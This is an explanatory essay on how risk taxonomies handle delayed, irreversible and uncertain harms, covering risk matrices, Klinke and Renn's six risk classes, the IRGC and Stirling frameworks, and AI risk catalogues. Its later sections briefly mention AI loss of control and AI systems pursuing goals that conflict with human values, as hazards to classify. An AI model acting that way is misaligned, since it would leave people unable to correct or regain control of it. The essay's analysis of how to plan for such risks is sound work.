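# How risk taxonomies handle slow-onset, irreversible and uncertain AI risks

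## What does an ordinary risk assessment measure, and what does it leave out?

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Governments use it to choose which emergencies to prepare for, and regulators use it to decide which products need rules. Since nobody can prepare for everything, most assessments rank the risks. A risk taxonomy sorts dangers into kinds, so that those needing similar treatment are grouped together. Governments, companies and researchers now apply both tools to artificial intelligence (AI), where some possible harms have no track record, might build up over years, or might be impossible to undo.

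An ordinary risk assessment ranks harms by how likely they are and how much damage they would do. These two measures are enough for many everyday dangers, but they leave out most of what a planner needs to know about others.

### Likelihood times damage

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a volcano, a toxic chemical or faulty software. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) use a distinction from disaster research between hazard, exposure (the people and property within the hazard's reach) and vulnerability (how easily they come to harm). A volcano on an empty island is a hazard that puts nobody at risk. If people live near a volcano, an evacuation plan lowers their vulnerability but doesn't change the chance of an eruption.

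The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of "risk" in wide use, including the unwanted event itself, its cause and its probability. Another of the five, now standard in many disciplines, is the probability of a harm multiplied by the size of its damage, also called the expected loss. If an accident would kill 50 people and has a 2% chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss is one death a year. Mathematicians have calculated such products since the 17th century, but risk analysts began calling them "risk" only after the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American assessment of accidents at nuclear power plants.

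Expected loss is an average, and no single year matches it. In most years nobody dies, and in a bad one 50 people do. The average describes experience well only over many years or many similar plants. Zanotti and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act uses the same two elements, defining risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

### How a risk matrix ranks dangers

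Assessors often lack exact figures for either quantity, so they use bands. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The designers give each cell a rating or colour beforehand, and the assessor puts each danger in a cell. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies, uses one. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) lists the register's five likelihood bands as under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) gives a future pandemic a catastrophic impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%.

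The bands widen steeply along the scale, which readers can miss when the labels run from 1 to 5. In two online experiments with 2,699 participants, Sutherland and colleagues found that a matrix was not always easier to understand than a short text with the same information. Labels that grew in proportion to the bands, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, improved comprehension.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to hazards of very different sizes, or rate the smaller of two hazards higher. Cox also noted that the inputs depend on judgement, so two users may give opposite ratings to the same hazard.

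Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains the geometric cause of this misranking. On a plot of likelihood against impact, points with the same expected loss form a downward-sloping curve, because a larger impact must go with a smaller likelihood to keep their product the same. The edges of the matrix's cells are vertical or horizontal, so they cannot follow the curve. Along any edge between a higher-rated and a lower-rated cell, some dangers in the lower-rated cell therefore have a greater expected loss than some in the higher-rated one.

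The problem is worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones common, a frequent pattern in practice. Cox demonstrated this with a four-cell matrix and a set of hazards whose frequency falls steadily as their severity rises. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, the line between "low" and "high" is at 0.5 on each, and frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 scores high on one scale and low on the other, so the matrix rates it medium, and its expected loss is 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 scores low on both, so the matrix rates it low, but its expected loss is 0.14. The same reversal holds for any medium and any low hazard in this set, apart from ties at the dividing lines, so picking one of the two at random would identify the larger expected loss more often than the matrix does.

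It is less clear how often risk matrices misrank real hazards. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested this on Canadian data about infections from blood transfusions, where the more severe infections were rarer. The "low" category held calculated risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range, but the real infections did not produce a misranking. One appeared only after the researchers generated four more data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these fell in the medium category with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with a risk of 10 on the same curve fell in the low category. The researchers concluded that public health bodies should keep using the matrix to inform decisions, but not to determine them. That seems fair, because the loss of detail is large and easy to find, while reversals depend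 on which hazards are being ranked.

In criticizing risk matrices, Cox treats expected loss as the correct answer and judges matrices by how well they reproduce it. A matrix that reproduced it perfectly would still leave out whatever expected loss omits.

### One harm of 100 units

A harm with a 10% chance of doing 100 units of damage, whether the units are lives or millions of pounds, has an expected loss of 10 units. The table changes one feature of this harm at a time. Its third row uses discounting, which counts a future loss as smaller than the same loss today. At 3.5% a year, 100 units of damage 30 years from now count as about 36 today.

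| Version of the harm | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One loss, now | 0.10 × 100 | 10 |
| The same loss every year for 20 years, without discounting | 0.10 × 100 × 20 | 200 |
| One loss in 30 years, with a 3.5% annual discount | 0.10 × 100 ÷ 1.035³⁰ | about 3.6 |
| One loss, now, with a probability anywhere from 1% to 40% | 0.01 × 100 to 0.40 × 100 | 1 to 40 |

All four versions can land in the same cell. A 10% chance belongs in the British 5–25% band. If the impact scale measures immediate damage, the first three versions score the same, although the second has more than 50 times the expected loss of the third. The probability in the last row spans three bands. An assessor who must choose one cell will probably pick one near the middle, so the record will not show the range. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz identify this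 failure to show uncertainty as a weakness of the ordinary matrix, and test an alternative in which health workers draw an area on the grid to show how unsure they are.

Different conventions would separate some of these cases but create other problems. An assessor who adds up all 20 years of damage would enter 2,000 units instead of 100 and move the recurring harm to a higher impact band. The late harm is harder to place. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines likelihood on the British register as the chance that a plausible worst case occurs at least once within the assessment period. If that period is short, damage 30 years away may not count unless the assessor dates the harm from its cause. The figure of 3.6 also depends on the chosen discount rate, and at 1% a year it would be 7.4.

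The table also doesn't record whether a loss can be repaired. A burnt warehouse and a burnt archive might each count as a loss of 100 units, though the owner can rebuild the warehouse and nobody can replace the lost documents.

In *Prometheus Unbound*, a study of how to evaluate and classify risks, Klinke and Renn (1999) argue that probability times damage matches the real threat more or less closely when the statistics are solid, catastrophe is unlikely, and the damage is reversible and neither widespread nor long-lasting. When any of these conditions fails, they consider it inadequate to simply weigh risks against benefits, and regard extra caution as reasonable. They sort risks into six classes according to which condition fails.

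### When nobody knows the odds

The best-known of these distinctions comes from the economist Frank Knight. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) used "risk" for cases where people can measure the odds and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. A fire insurer faces risk. It cannot tell which house will burn, but it can estimate from past records roughly how many in 100,000 will, and insuring them all turns an unpredictable event into a fairly steady cost. The founder of a firm with an entirely new product faces uncertainty, because there are no similar cases to count.

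Knight qualified his distinction between risk and uncertainty. He argued that someone who treats a single decision as an isolated case will turn an opinion into rough odds and act on them much as if they were measured, so uncertainty makes no practical difference to a one-off choice. But he also thought that sensible people seldom see a decision as wholly isolated, except when their life or entire fortune is at stake.

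The objection has force, since anyone who has to act needs some estimate, but two estimates of "10%" can differ in how reliable they are. Treating odds as known is always a simplification because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, even supposedly known probabilities are strictly certain only in idealised examples with fair dice and coins. The simplification is safe for the failure rate of a machine part with a long service record, but much less safe for an expert's guess about a new type of part, which the expert should expect to revise as evidence comes in.

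Decision theorists speak of uncertainty when they can narrow a probability only to a range, like the 1% to 40% above, and some use "ignorance" for cases with no information about probabilities. In a deeper form of ignorance, the harmful outcome is missing from the list of outcomes being assessed. Before car makers introduced air bags on a large scale around 1990, safety engineers ran crash tests with dummies of many sizes, including some representing infants and pregnant women. The bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers reduced these injuries only by studying real accidents. Klinke and Renn use "incertitude" for everything from statistical error to plain ignorance. The related term "deep uncertainty" means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes.

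AI systems that people can adapt to many tasks are a current example of a technology whose risks are hard to quantify. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, note that it is easy to foresee someone tricking a code-writing system into producing malicious software, but they could not see how to assign a probability to this before the system is in wide use. Exposure and vulnerability are also hard to estimate, because developers do not know in advance who will use such a system or for what.

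### Permanence and timing

Damage is irreversible in the strict sense if nothing can restore the situation that existed before it. In a looser sense, it is also irreversible if restoration is possible but would cost more than people would accept. The extinction of a species is irreversible in the strict sense, at least with present technology. The poisoning of an aquifer is irreversible in the looser sense if engineers could clean the water, but only for more than the region can afford.

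Persistence is how long damage lasts, and reversibility is whether it can be repaired. Klinke and Renn give cleaning water and replanting forests as examples of restoration. A river may stay polluted for 40 years and then recover once the factories upstream close and a clean-up begins, in which case the damage was persistent but reversible. The two properties are easy to confuse because irreversible damage usually lasts as well. Planners need to distinguish them because they can set money aside to repair long-lasting damage if it is reversible, but have to prevent irreversible damage.

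A harm is delayed when a long time passes between the event that triggers it and the damage. Someone who breathes in asbestos dust may feel well and show few signs of disease for decades before falling ill. Slow-onset harm builds up gradually, and no single event marks its start. When wind and rain carry off a little topsoil each year, the loss begins at once and could be measured from the first season, but a farmer could not name the day the field began to fail.

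Damage can also begin immediately but be discovered late. A pipe leaking behind a wall starts to rot the timber straight away, but the owner finds out three years later, when the floor gives way. Better inspection would have shortened that delay. If a disease takes 30 years to develop after someone inhales harmful dust, inspection cannot detect it before then, though a record of who was exposed may show where to look for it. If an assessment records only "three years" or "30 years", readers cannot tell whether the damage or its discovery was delayed.

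### Two AI hazards

Loss of control is a possible harm in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Reversibility is therefore part of its definition. Estimates of its likelihood have to rest on judgement, because there is no long record of cases to count.

Mass unemployment here means a large and lasting fall in paid work caused by automation, across the whole economy and not only in some occupations. It could have no clear start date, and it might still be reversible after decades.

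## How do risk researchers separate uncertain, irreversible and delayed harms?

Knowing that a harm is permanent or slow helps a planner only if it changes the plan. The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a group of scientists who advise the German government, applied this principle in its annual report for 1998 by sorting global environmental risks into classes and then choosing strategies for each class. Ortwin Renn, a council member, and Andreas Klinke, a research associate, were mainly responsible for the classes and explained the whole scheme in *Prometheus Unbound*.

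### Eight criteria and three areas

Klinke and Renn judge a risk by eight criteria: probability, extent of damage, incertitude, ubiquity, persistence, irreversibility, delay and potential of mobilisation. Ubiquity is how widely the damage spreads. Potential of mobilisation is how strongly the risk offends people's interests or values and so causes fear, protest or conflict.

The criteria beyond probability and damage come from research on how people perceive risk. Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland were among the countries that already used or had proposed such criteria. Some of these criteria also raise questions of fairness, because widespread damage can affect people who gained nothing from its cause and persistent damage can affect later generations.

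The assessor then places the risk in one of three areas. A risk in the normal area is small, well understood and reversible, so regulators can simply compare its costs with its benefits. A risk in the intolerable area calls for a ban or a rapid replacement. For risks in the intermediate area, regulators try to reduce the danger, though not to zero, or learn more about it until the risk belongs in the normal area.

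The line between the intermediate and intolerable areas is vague. Klinke and Renn describe both as areas where assessments are unreliable, catastrophe is possible, and damage may be global or irreversible. They give no numerical threshold between the two, so somebody has to judge how much danger is too much. They accept this and treat classification as expert deliberation for political decisions, not as a purely scientific task. They expect the sorting to be almost automatic when experts agree on the data, and suggest methods such as a Delphi procedure for cases where experts disagree. In a Delphi procedure, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

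### The six classes

If each of the eight criteria were rated only ordinary or extreme, there would be 256 possible combinations. Klinke and Renn considered that many classes useless for policy. Some criteria also tend to occur together, and some combinations have few or no real examples. Klinke and Renn settled on six classes, each defined by one or more extreme values, and named them after figures in Greek myth.

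| Class | Probability | Damage | Deciding criterion | Example | First strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low | High | Rare but disastrous | Nuclear power plants, dams | Reduce the possible disaster |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | Unknown probability | Earthquakes, AIDS | Find out the probability |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Both quantities unknown | Some uses of genetic engineering, BSE ("mad cow disease") | Apply the precautionary principle strictly |
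| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain | Persistent, widespread and irreversible damage | Long-lasting organic pollutants | Develop substitutes |
| Cassandra | High | High | Long delay | Climate change caused by humans | Strengthen long-term responsibility |
| Medusa | Low | Low | Strong public fear or protest | Electromagnetic fields | Build confidence |

Klinke and Renn name classes of risk after figures from Greek mythology. Damocles sat at a banquet beneath a sword hanging by a thread that could have broken at any moment. The Cyclops had one eye, and assessors of a Cyclops risk can see the possible damage clearly but not its probability. People may not have observed a volcano long enough to find a pattern in its eruptions, or human behaviour may keep changing the odds, as with the danger from nuclear early-warning systems. Klinke and Renn cite a study by the Peace Research Institute in Frankfurt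 that found considerable maintenance problems in the Russian system. Medusa risks, named after the figure whose appearance turned people to stone, frighten the public, but experts consider them small.

Klinke and Renn left two groups of harms out of their risk classes. They excluded severe harms that are almost certain to happen because they considered these plainly unacceptable. In *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (2006), they also excluded small accidents that claim many victims in total, such as car crashes. The second exclusion matters for slow-onset harm because a large loss can build up from many small ones without any single disaster.

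### Pythia, Pandora and Cassandra

Pythia, the priestess of the oracle at Delphi, always gave ambiguous prophecies. A listener might learn that great danger was near, but not how likely it was, how bad it would be or whom it would strike. Klinke and Renn's best example of a suspected danger of this kind was the BSE epidemic in cattle. They also included a sudden collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet and self-reinforcing warming.

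For a Pythia risk, they put precaution first and research second, because nobody knows how large the damage could become. Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Regulators might require a factory to keep emissions as low as reasonably achievable, or permit a new crop only in certain places and for a limited time. For a Cyclops risk, research comes first, because the largest possible loss is already fairly clear.

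Klinke and Renn reserve the Pandora's box class for damage that is at once widespread, persistent and irreversible, and for which compensation is hardly possible. The name refers to the myth in which nobody could put the evils back once they had escaped from the box. Their examples include persistent organic pollutants, which are chemicals that break down very slowly, and endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones. In their 2006 article, they add that people often discover the damage only after its cause has spread everywhere.

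The first task with a Pandora risk is to find a substitute for whatever causes it. Governments can pay for research and subsidise other ways of making the same product, then ban the harmful substance or limit how much of it companies may release. These measures need international agreement if the substance crosses borders. Emergency management is the lowest priority, which makes sense if the damage is hard to contain and impossible to undo.

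Cassandra risks are named after the Trojan prophetess who correctly foretold the Greek victory but whose fellow citizens did not take her seriously. Experts know that these risks are probable and severe, but the damage lies far in the future. Klinke and Renn argue that regulators would certainly step in if the delay were shorter. The delay makes people feel falsely safe, and they can excuse inaction by assuming that someone will find a remedy in time. Elected governments also have little reason to spend money on problems that will appear several elections later.

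Fifty years of research may produce a remedy, but waiting for one is justified only if there is some reason to expect it and the delay would not make the harm much worse. For Cassandra risks, Klinke and Renn suggest measures that do not depend on a future discovery, including codes of conduct for multinational companies, lasting international institutions, and funds to soften the later consequences. They also want governments to keep reducing the risk in the meantime, through substitutes and limits on quantities.

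### Three styles of management

Klinke and Renn assign two classes to each of three management styles. Damocles and Cyclops risks mainly need science-based management, because at least the possible damage is fairly well known. At a chemical plant, engineers would try to shrink the worst possible accident, add backup systems and train emergency crews. Klinke and Renn also recommend strict liability, under which operators pay for any damage even if they were not at fault. This gives operators a financial reason to study and reduce the danger.

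Pythia and Pandora risks mainly need precautionary management, in which regulators act before the evidence is complete. Cassandra and Medusa risks mainly need discursive management, which relies on discussion among experts, officials and the public. A regulator can still use any of the three styles for any class, and by 2006 Klinke and Renn were recommending a mixture of science and precaution for Cyclops risks.

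The 2006 article also matches each style to a form of discussion. For Damocles and Cyclops, experts discuss the facts until they have a consistent explanation and understand where they still differ. For Pythia and Pandora, interest groups join the experts to decide how much uncertainty to accept in return for a possible benefit. For Cassandra and Medusa, citizens also take part, for example through mediation, because the dispute is about values and fairness.

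Pairing Cassandra with Medusa is the least convincing of the three pairings. People worry too little about Cassandra risks and too much about Medusa risks, so the same discussion would have to alarm one audience and calm another. For a Medusa risk such as electromagnetic fields, giving the public trusted information and a say in licensing could remove much of the problem. For a Cassandra risk, a fully informed public might still prefer to leave the harm to later generations. The funds and quantity limits on Klinke and Renn's list would probably do more than discussion, although governments may need public support to introduce them.

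### How one substance changes class

A risk can move from one class to another. Klinke and Renn illustrate this with a hypothetical substance. Many countries use it, it persists for a long time, and scientists have good reason to suspect that it has irreversible effects. It begins as a Pandora risk in the upper part of the intermediate area, because the range of plausible estimates extends into the intolerable area. Regulators can then try to learn more about the risk, limit it, or both.

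If research confirms that a substance is persistent or has irreversible effects, it moves into the intolerable area, and governments should replace or ban it. But if the damage appears long after exposure, a ban can do little about past exposure, and the substance moves towards the Cassandra class.

Delayed harm can continue after its cause is banned. If 1,000 people a year are newly exposed to a substance and 5% of them fall ill 30 years later, about 30,000 people will have been exposed by the time the first patients appear. A ban at that point would protect everyone not yet exposed, but about 1,500 people would still fall ill.

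Now suppose that governments manage to confine the substance to a few places before anyone learns more about its effects. Damage can no longer spread everywhere, so it becomes a Pythia risk, with both main quantities still uncertain. If scientists then work out how much damage it could do, and the amount is large, it becomes a Cyclops risk. Its next class depends on what they find out about the probability:

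- If the probability is low, the substance becomes a Damocles risk.
- If the probability is high and the damage comes late, it becomes a Cassandra risk.
- If the probability is high and the damage comes soon, it moves into the intolerable area, and governments ban or quickly replace it.

Technical measures might also reduce the damage enough to bring the substance into the normal area. If the measures fail and it remains a Damocles risk, governments have to decide whether its benefits justify a small chance of disaster. If the measures succeed but the public isn't convinced, the substance passes through the Medusa class. Klinke and Renn compare this with German protests against trains carrying nuclear waste, whose radiation the two researchers considered a low risk to health.

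The example makes the scheme more useful, because each new piece of evidence leads to a different action. But when the substance moves from Pandora to Pythia, its effects may still be just as irreversible, only in fewer places. A reader who later finds it listed under Cyclops or Damocles could not tell that the damage might be permanent.

### Classifying scenarios

Klinke and Renn's summary table lists the "greenhouse effect" as a typical Pythia risk and "anthropogenic climate change" as a typical Cassandra risk. Both phrases refer to the warming people cause by releasing gases such as carbon dioxide. Taken literally, the table gives the same hazard an uncertain probability in one row and a high probability in another.

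Klinke and Renn's description of Pythia removes most of the contradiction. It refers to sudden changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, whose consequences would be far worse than those of gradual climate change. Gradual warming was already probable and well understood in 1999, but its worst effects were decades away. A sudden collapse was possible, but nobody could say how likely it was or how much damage it would do. Klinke and Renn classified two scenarios of the same hazard, where a scenario is one particular way a hazard could lead to harm, including its scale and timing.

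The risks of nuclear technology also fall into different classes. An accident at a power plant belongs to Damocles, a failure of a nuclear early-warning system to Cyclops, and public anger over waste transport to Medusa. Neither nuclear technology nor artificial intelligence as a whole fits a single class, so an assessor has to specify what happens, to whom and over what period before choosing one.

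A drawback of classifying scenarios is that the choice of scenario can decide the result. A company that wants a mild classification could describe a mild accident. Regulators can limit this by requiring several scenarios for each hazard, including a severe one, before anyone assigns a class. A hazard may then need several strategies at once. For climate change, governments could set up long-term funds for gradual warming and pay for research into the ice sheets.

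### Harms that are both late and uncertain

A harm can be delayed and uncertain at the same time, but the Cassandra class requires a high and well-known probability. If the probability is unknown, the assessor has to choose Cyclops, Pythia or Pandora, none of which uses delay as a deciding criterion.

Two of Klinke and Renn's examples have this problem. People who eat beef from cattle with BSE can develop a fatal brain disease, but symptoms may take many years to appear, so in the late 1990s nobody knew how many people would eventually fall ill. The harm from BSE was both delayed and uncertain, but its place in the Pythia class reflects only the uncertainty. Klinke and Renn put AIDS in the Cyclops class, although untreated people usually develop it years after infection with HIV.

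A long delay between exposure and harm slows down research. If a disease takes 30 years to develop, a study of newly exposed people may have to run for 30 years, unless animal experiments or early signs in the body give an answer sooner. Defenders of the scheme could argue that a late and uncertain harm can move from the Pythia class to Cassandra once scientists establish that it is probable, but it could remain in Pythia for most of the time in which action would help.

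This matters less if regulators follow the Pythia strategy, because they would then take precautions without waiting for the research. The strategy also includes a relief fund and an international risk board. But Klinke and Renn list one measure, strengthening the long-term responsibility of governments and companies (for example through codes of conduct), only for Cassandra risks. For a harm that is both late and uncertain, a planner would have to combine the Pythia and Cassandra measures.

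Slow-onset harm fits even less well, because Klinke and Renn measure delay from an "initial event", and a field that loses a little topsoil each year has no such event. They mention damage that accumulates over a long time when they describe the intermediate and intolerable areas, but none of their eight criteria measures how gradually damage builds up. In practice they seem to stretch the meaning of delay, since they list the destabilisation of land ecosystems under Cassandra.

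### Do the classes exclude one another?

The six classes overlap because they depend on different kinds of facts, and one risk can be extreme in several of these respects. Damocles depends on the size of the probability and the damage, Cyclops and Pythia on what experts know, and Pandora largely on the nature of the damage. Cassandra and Medusa depend partly on how people react.

Klinke and Renn place the loss of biological diversity in their Cassandra class. The extinction of a species is also irreversible, and losses of species can be widespread, so this risk would fit their Pandora class if that class did not also require uncertainty. Their Damocles class includes both dams and meteorite impacts because they do not treat irreversibility as decisive there. People can rebuild a town after a dam bursts, but a large enough meteorite could wipe out whole species.

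Klinke and Renn also distinguish Pythia from Pandora inconsistently. In one table, they call the probability and damage of both classes uncertain. In another, they list Pythia under "uncertainty" and Pandora under "ignorance", which would make Pandora the less understood class. Yet their hypothetical substance moves from Pandora to Pythia because governments contain it, although nobody has learned anything new about its effects. The spread and permanence of the damage seem to be a better test for Pandora than the degree of ignorance.

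The three areas raise a similar difficulty. According to WBGU's *Categorization according to risk classes* (2000), decision-makers use the six classes to sort risks in the transitional area, between normal and intolerable. But Klinke and Renn place Cassandra risks in the intolerable area and say experts would place Medusa risks in the normal area. Perhaps these two classes describe a mismatch between a risk and the response to it. Governments treat a Cassandra risk as less serious than its probability and damage warrant, while public fear makes a Medusa risk harder to treat as normal.

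An assessor should keep a risk's scores on all eight criteria along with its class name, because the scores preserve facts that the name leaves out. In 2006 Klinke and Renn themselves wanted expert discussions to produce such a profile for each risk. The class is still useful because it can suggest which action to take first.

Other critics questioned the scheme's concept of risk. In *A new perspective on Renn and Klinke's approach to risk evaluation and management*, Kristensen, Aven and Ford (2006) argued that a different concept could simplify and improve how assessors describe risk, and they proposed another set of characteristics. The concept of risk matters for incertitude, which Klinke and Renn grade only for probability and damage, although experts can be just as unsure whether damage is reversible or how long it will take to appear. Scientists only suspect that the invented substance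 has irreversible effects, for example, and the scheme has no separate grade for the strength of that suspicion.

### Simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous risks

In 2005 the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent non-profit organisation that advises policymakers, published a framework with only four categories of risk: simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous. Renn, who led its development, bases the categories on the state of knowledge about each risk.

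A simple risk, such as slipping on icy steps, has an obvious cause and raises little dispute. The 2006 article by Klinke and Renn defines the other three terms. A risk is complex when many causes interact and researchers have trouble tracing the harm to any one of them. It is uncertain when experts have little confidence in their account of cause and effect, perhaps because of measurement errors, natural variation or missing knowledge. It is ambiguous when people accept the same data but disagree about what the data mean or what society should tolerate. For example, most analysts agree that pesticide residues in food pose an extremely low risk to health, yet many people demand strict rules.

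The main advantage of these categories is that they separate disagreement over values from lack of knowledge. More measurements might reveal the causes of a complex risk, but they will not settle a dispute about whether people should have to accept traces of pesticide in their food. The categories also show who needs to take part in a decision. Experts can work out causes, but resolving a conflict over values requires the people affected.

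The drawback is that the classification no longer separates risks by the properties of the harm. Delay appears only as one of several reasons why a risk may be complex, and the definitions do not mention persistence or irreversibility. Suppose experts know equally little about two chemicals, one of which might cause a rash for a week while the other might make people permanently infertile. Both risks would be classified as uncertain, but most people would want much stronger precautions against the second.

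These categories overlap too. IRGC (2017) describes many risks as complex, uncertain and even ambiguous. Klinke and Renn also point out that a simple causal relationship can be highly uncertain, and that some simple and almost certain risks cause controversy. So the four terms are more useful as questions to ask about a risk than as separate groups to sort risks into. Aven and Renn (2020) re-examined how to interpret the four categories and suggested a modified system.

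### How the WBGU scheme developed

Klinke and Renn kept all six classes in their 2006 article, so the four IRGC categories did not replace them at once. The article linked the three management styles to complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity. It also extended the scheme to systemic risks, which are so closely tied to the economy and society that damage in one place causes further damage elsewhere, called ripple effects. BSE, for instance, harmed cattle and people, and as a result farmers lost export markets and governments lost credibility.

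The 2006 list also gives more attention to fairness, with a separate criterion for cases in which some people receive the benefits while others bear the risk. Klinke and Renn reported that researchers in Stuttgart had divided the potential of mobilisation into four parts: injustice, psychological stress, social conflict, and effects that spill over into areas such as financial markets. The 2006 list still includes persistence, reversibility and delay.

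Klinke and Renn asked whether agencies had time to apply even eight criteria. They proposed keeping all eight but having officials sort the results into the three areas, like the colours of a traffic light. This gives officials a simple rule for action, but it does not settle where to draw the lines between the areas.

Later work focused more on the decision-making process. Renn's *Emerging Risks* addressed new risks for which people lack knowledge of both likelihood and magnitude. It first set out a procedure for governing these risks, then analysed the patterns they follow. Klinke and Renn's *The Coming of Age of Risk Governance* (2021) described an adaptive approach in which decision-makers combine expert knowledge with practical experience through deliberation. An adaptive process suits uncertain risks because decision-makers can revise a rule when they learn more. It helps less with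 irreversible harm if they learn from the damage itself.

### Stirling's matrix

Andy Stirling, a British researcher on science policy, separates two questions that the word "uncertain" often runs together. One is how well people know the probabilities, and the other is how well they know the possible outcomes. The answers give four conditions:

| | Outcomes well understood | Outcomes unclear or disputed |
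|---|---|---|
| Probabilities well founded | Risk | Ambiguity |
| Probabilities not well founded | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

IAI's *It is time for the world to embrace uncertainty*, which draws on Stirling's work, defines uncertainty as knowing the potential outcomes but not their likelihoods. For example, a town may know what a flood would destroy but have no record of how often the river floods. Under ignorance, people are unaware of what they don't know, as with the injuries from early air bags.

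Ambiguity can remain even when an outcome is certain. Engineers who build a dam know that the valley behind it will flood. The families who live there may see the loss of their homes as the main harm, while people in a city downstream mainly see a safer water supply, and better probability estimates would not settle their disagreement.

Stirling partly aims to stop assessors from treating every problem as if the odds were known. STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* gives a political reason to avoid this. A risk calculation can produce very different answers under different assumptions, so interested parties have an incentive to choose the assumptions that give the number they want. A single figure then looks more authoritative than it is. Aven's *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk* (2010) reports that Stirling considers risk assessment irrational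 and unscientific without strong knowledge of the probabilities and outcomes.

That conclusion seems too strong if it rules out every use of numbers. An assessor can give a range, list the assumptions behind it and show how the answer changes with them. Officials choosing between two flood defences may find such a range more useful than being told that the probability is unknown. The criticism does apply to an assessor who reports only the middle of the range, or who calculates a total loss from a list of outcomes that may omit important ones.

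Like the IRGC categories, the matrix does not cover the speed, duration or reversibility of damage. Accidents at nuclear power plants and gradual climate change would both count as "risk" in Stirling's sense, at least if Klinke and Renn are right that the probabilities and damage of both are fairly well known. But an accident could happen tomorrow, while the worst effects of warming arrive over decades.

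Assessors can use the matrix and the WBGU criteria together, because the matrix describes how much is known and the criteria mostly describe the harm. For each risk, they could record how well its probability, damage, delay, persistence and reversibility are known. They might then describe a new chemical as "probably irreversible, delay unknown, probability between 1% and 40%", a combination that none of the six classes covers.

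## What do catalogues of AI risk record about time, reversibility and uncertainty?

A catalogue of AI risks could record how quickly each harm builds up, whether it can be undone, and what is known about its probability. If each of these had its own field, a planner could list all the harms that build up slowly, all those that nobody could undo, or all those with an unknown probability. A catalogue with no field for speed can still include slow harms, but readers will find them only if they already know what to look for.

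### "Timing" in the MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database that combines other people's lists of AI risks. It began with 43 documents and by March 2025 contained 1,612 risks from 65 (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). The team added nine more documents that December (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025), and the journal version includes 1,725 risks from 74 (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI risk repository*, 2026). Combining the lists was useful because the average document in the 2025 version covered only 8 of the team's 24 categories of AI risk.

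These 24 subdomains, grouped into seven domains, are one of the repository's two classifications. They include "increased inequality and decline in employment quality" and "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The other classifies risks by cause, using three fields: entity (whether a human or an AI system causes the risk), intent and timing.

The timing field shows only whether a risk occurs before or after developers deploy the AI system. In the 2025 version, coders marked 13% of risks as pre-deployment, 62% as post-deployment and 25% as "other", and the 2026 version keeps the same division. Anyone filtering the 2025 version for post-deployment risks would get about 1,000 entries, with no way to separate failures that last minutes from declines that last decades. If one AI system lost a hospital's appointments for an afternoon and another missed early tumours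 for ten years, both risks would have the codes "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment", even though staff could rebook the appointments but not reverse deaths from the missed tumours.

Coders entered each risk as its source presented it, without interpretation, so the "other" code means only that the source gave no clear time. It doesn't record uncertainty, since scientists may understand such a risk well or hardly at all.

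*Astra* (2026) divides timing more finely, into development, deployment and usage. These are still stages in a product's life and don't show how fast a harm occurs, so excessive reliance on an AI system falls under usage whether it takes a week or ten years to take hold.

### What sorting by cause is good for

Most catalogues sort risks by cause or by subject. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) compares several and finds that they commonly separate technical from non-technical risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks result from the widespread use of general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task. The report puts loss of control under malfunctions, along with unreliable output, and puts labour market effects under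 systemic risks, along with threats to human autonomy.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, sorts risks into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursue goals that conflict with what people want) and systemic risks, because the cause of a risk suggests who could prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also attaches measures to each type of cause, including checks on customers' identities against deliberate harm and analysis of why past systems failed against unintended harm. Sorting risks by subject helps in a similar way, since a labour ministry can go straight to the entries on employment.

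There is probably a practical reason too. A coder can often tell from one sentence whether a harm is deliberate, but whether people could reverse it depends on the scenario and how they respond, which a short description rarely covers.

Grouping harms by cause can mislead planners, because harms with the same kind of cause may need different responses. A user can correct a chatbot's wrong answer, but loss of control by definition leaves no clear way to regain it. A government that budgeted for "malfunctions" as one group might set aside money for repairs when loss of control calls for prevention.

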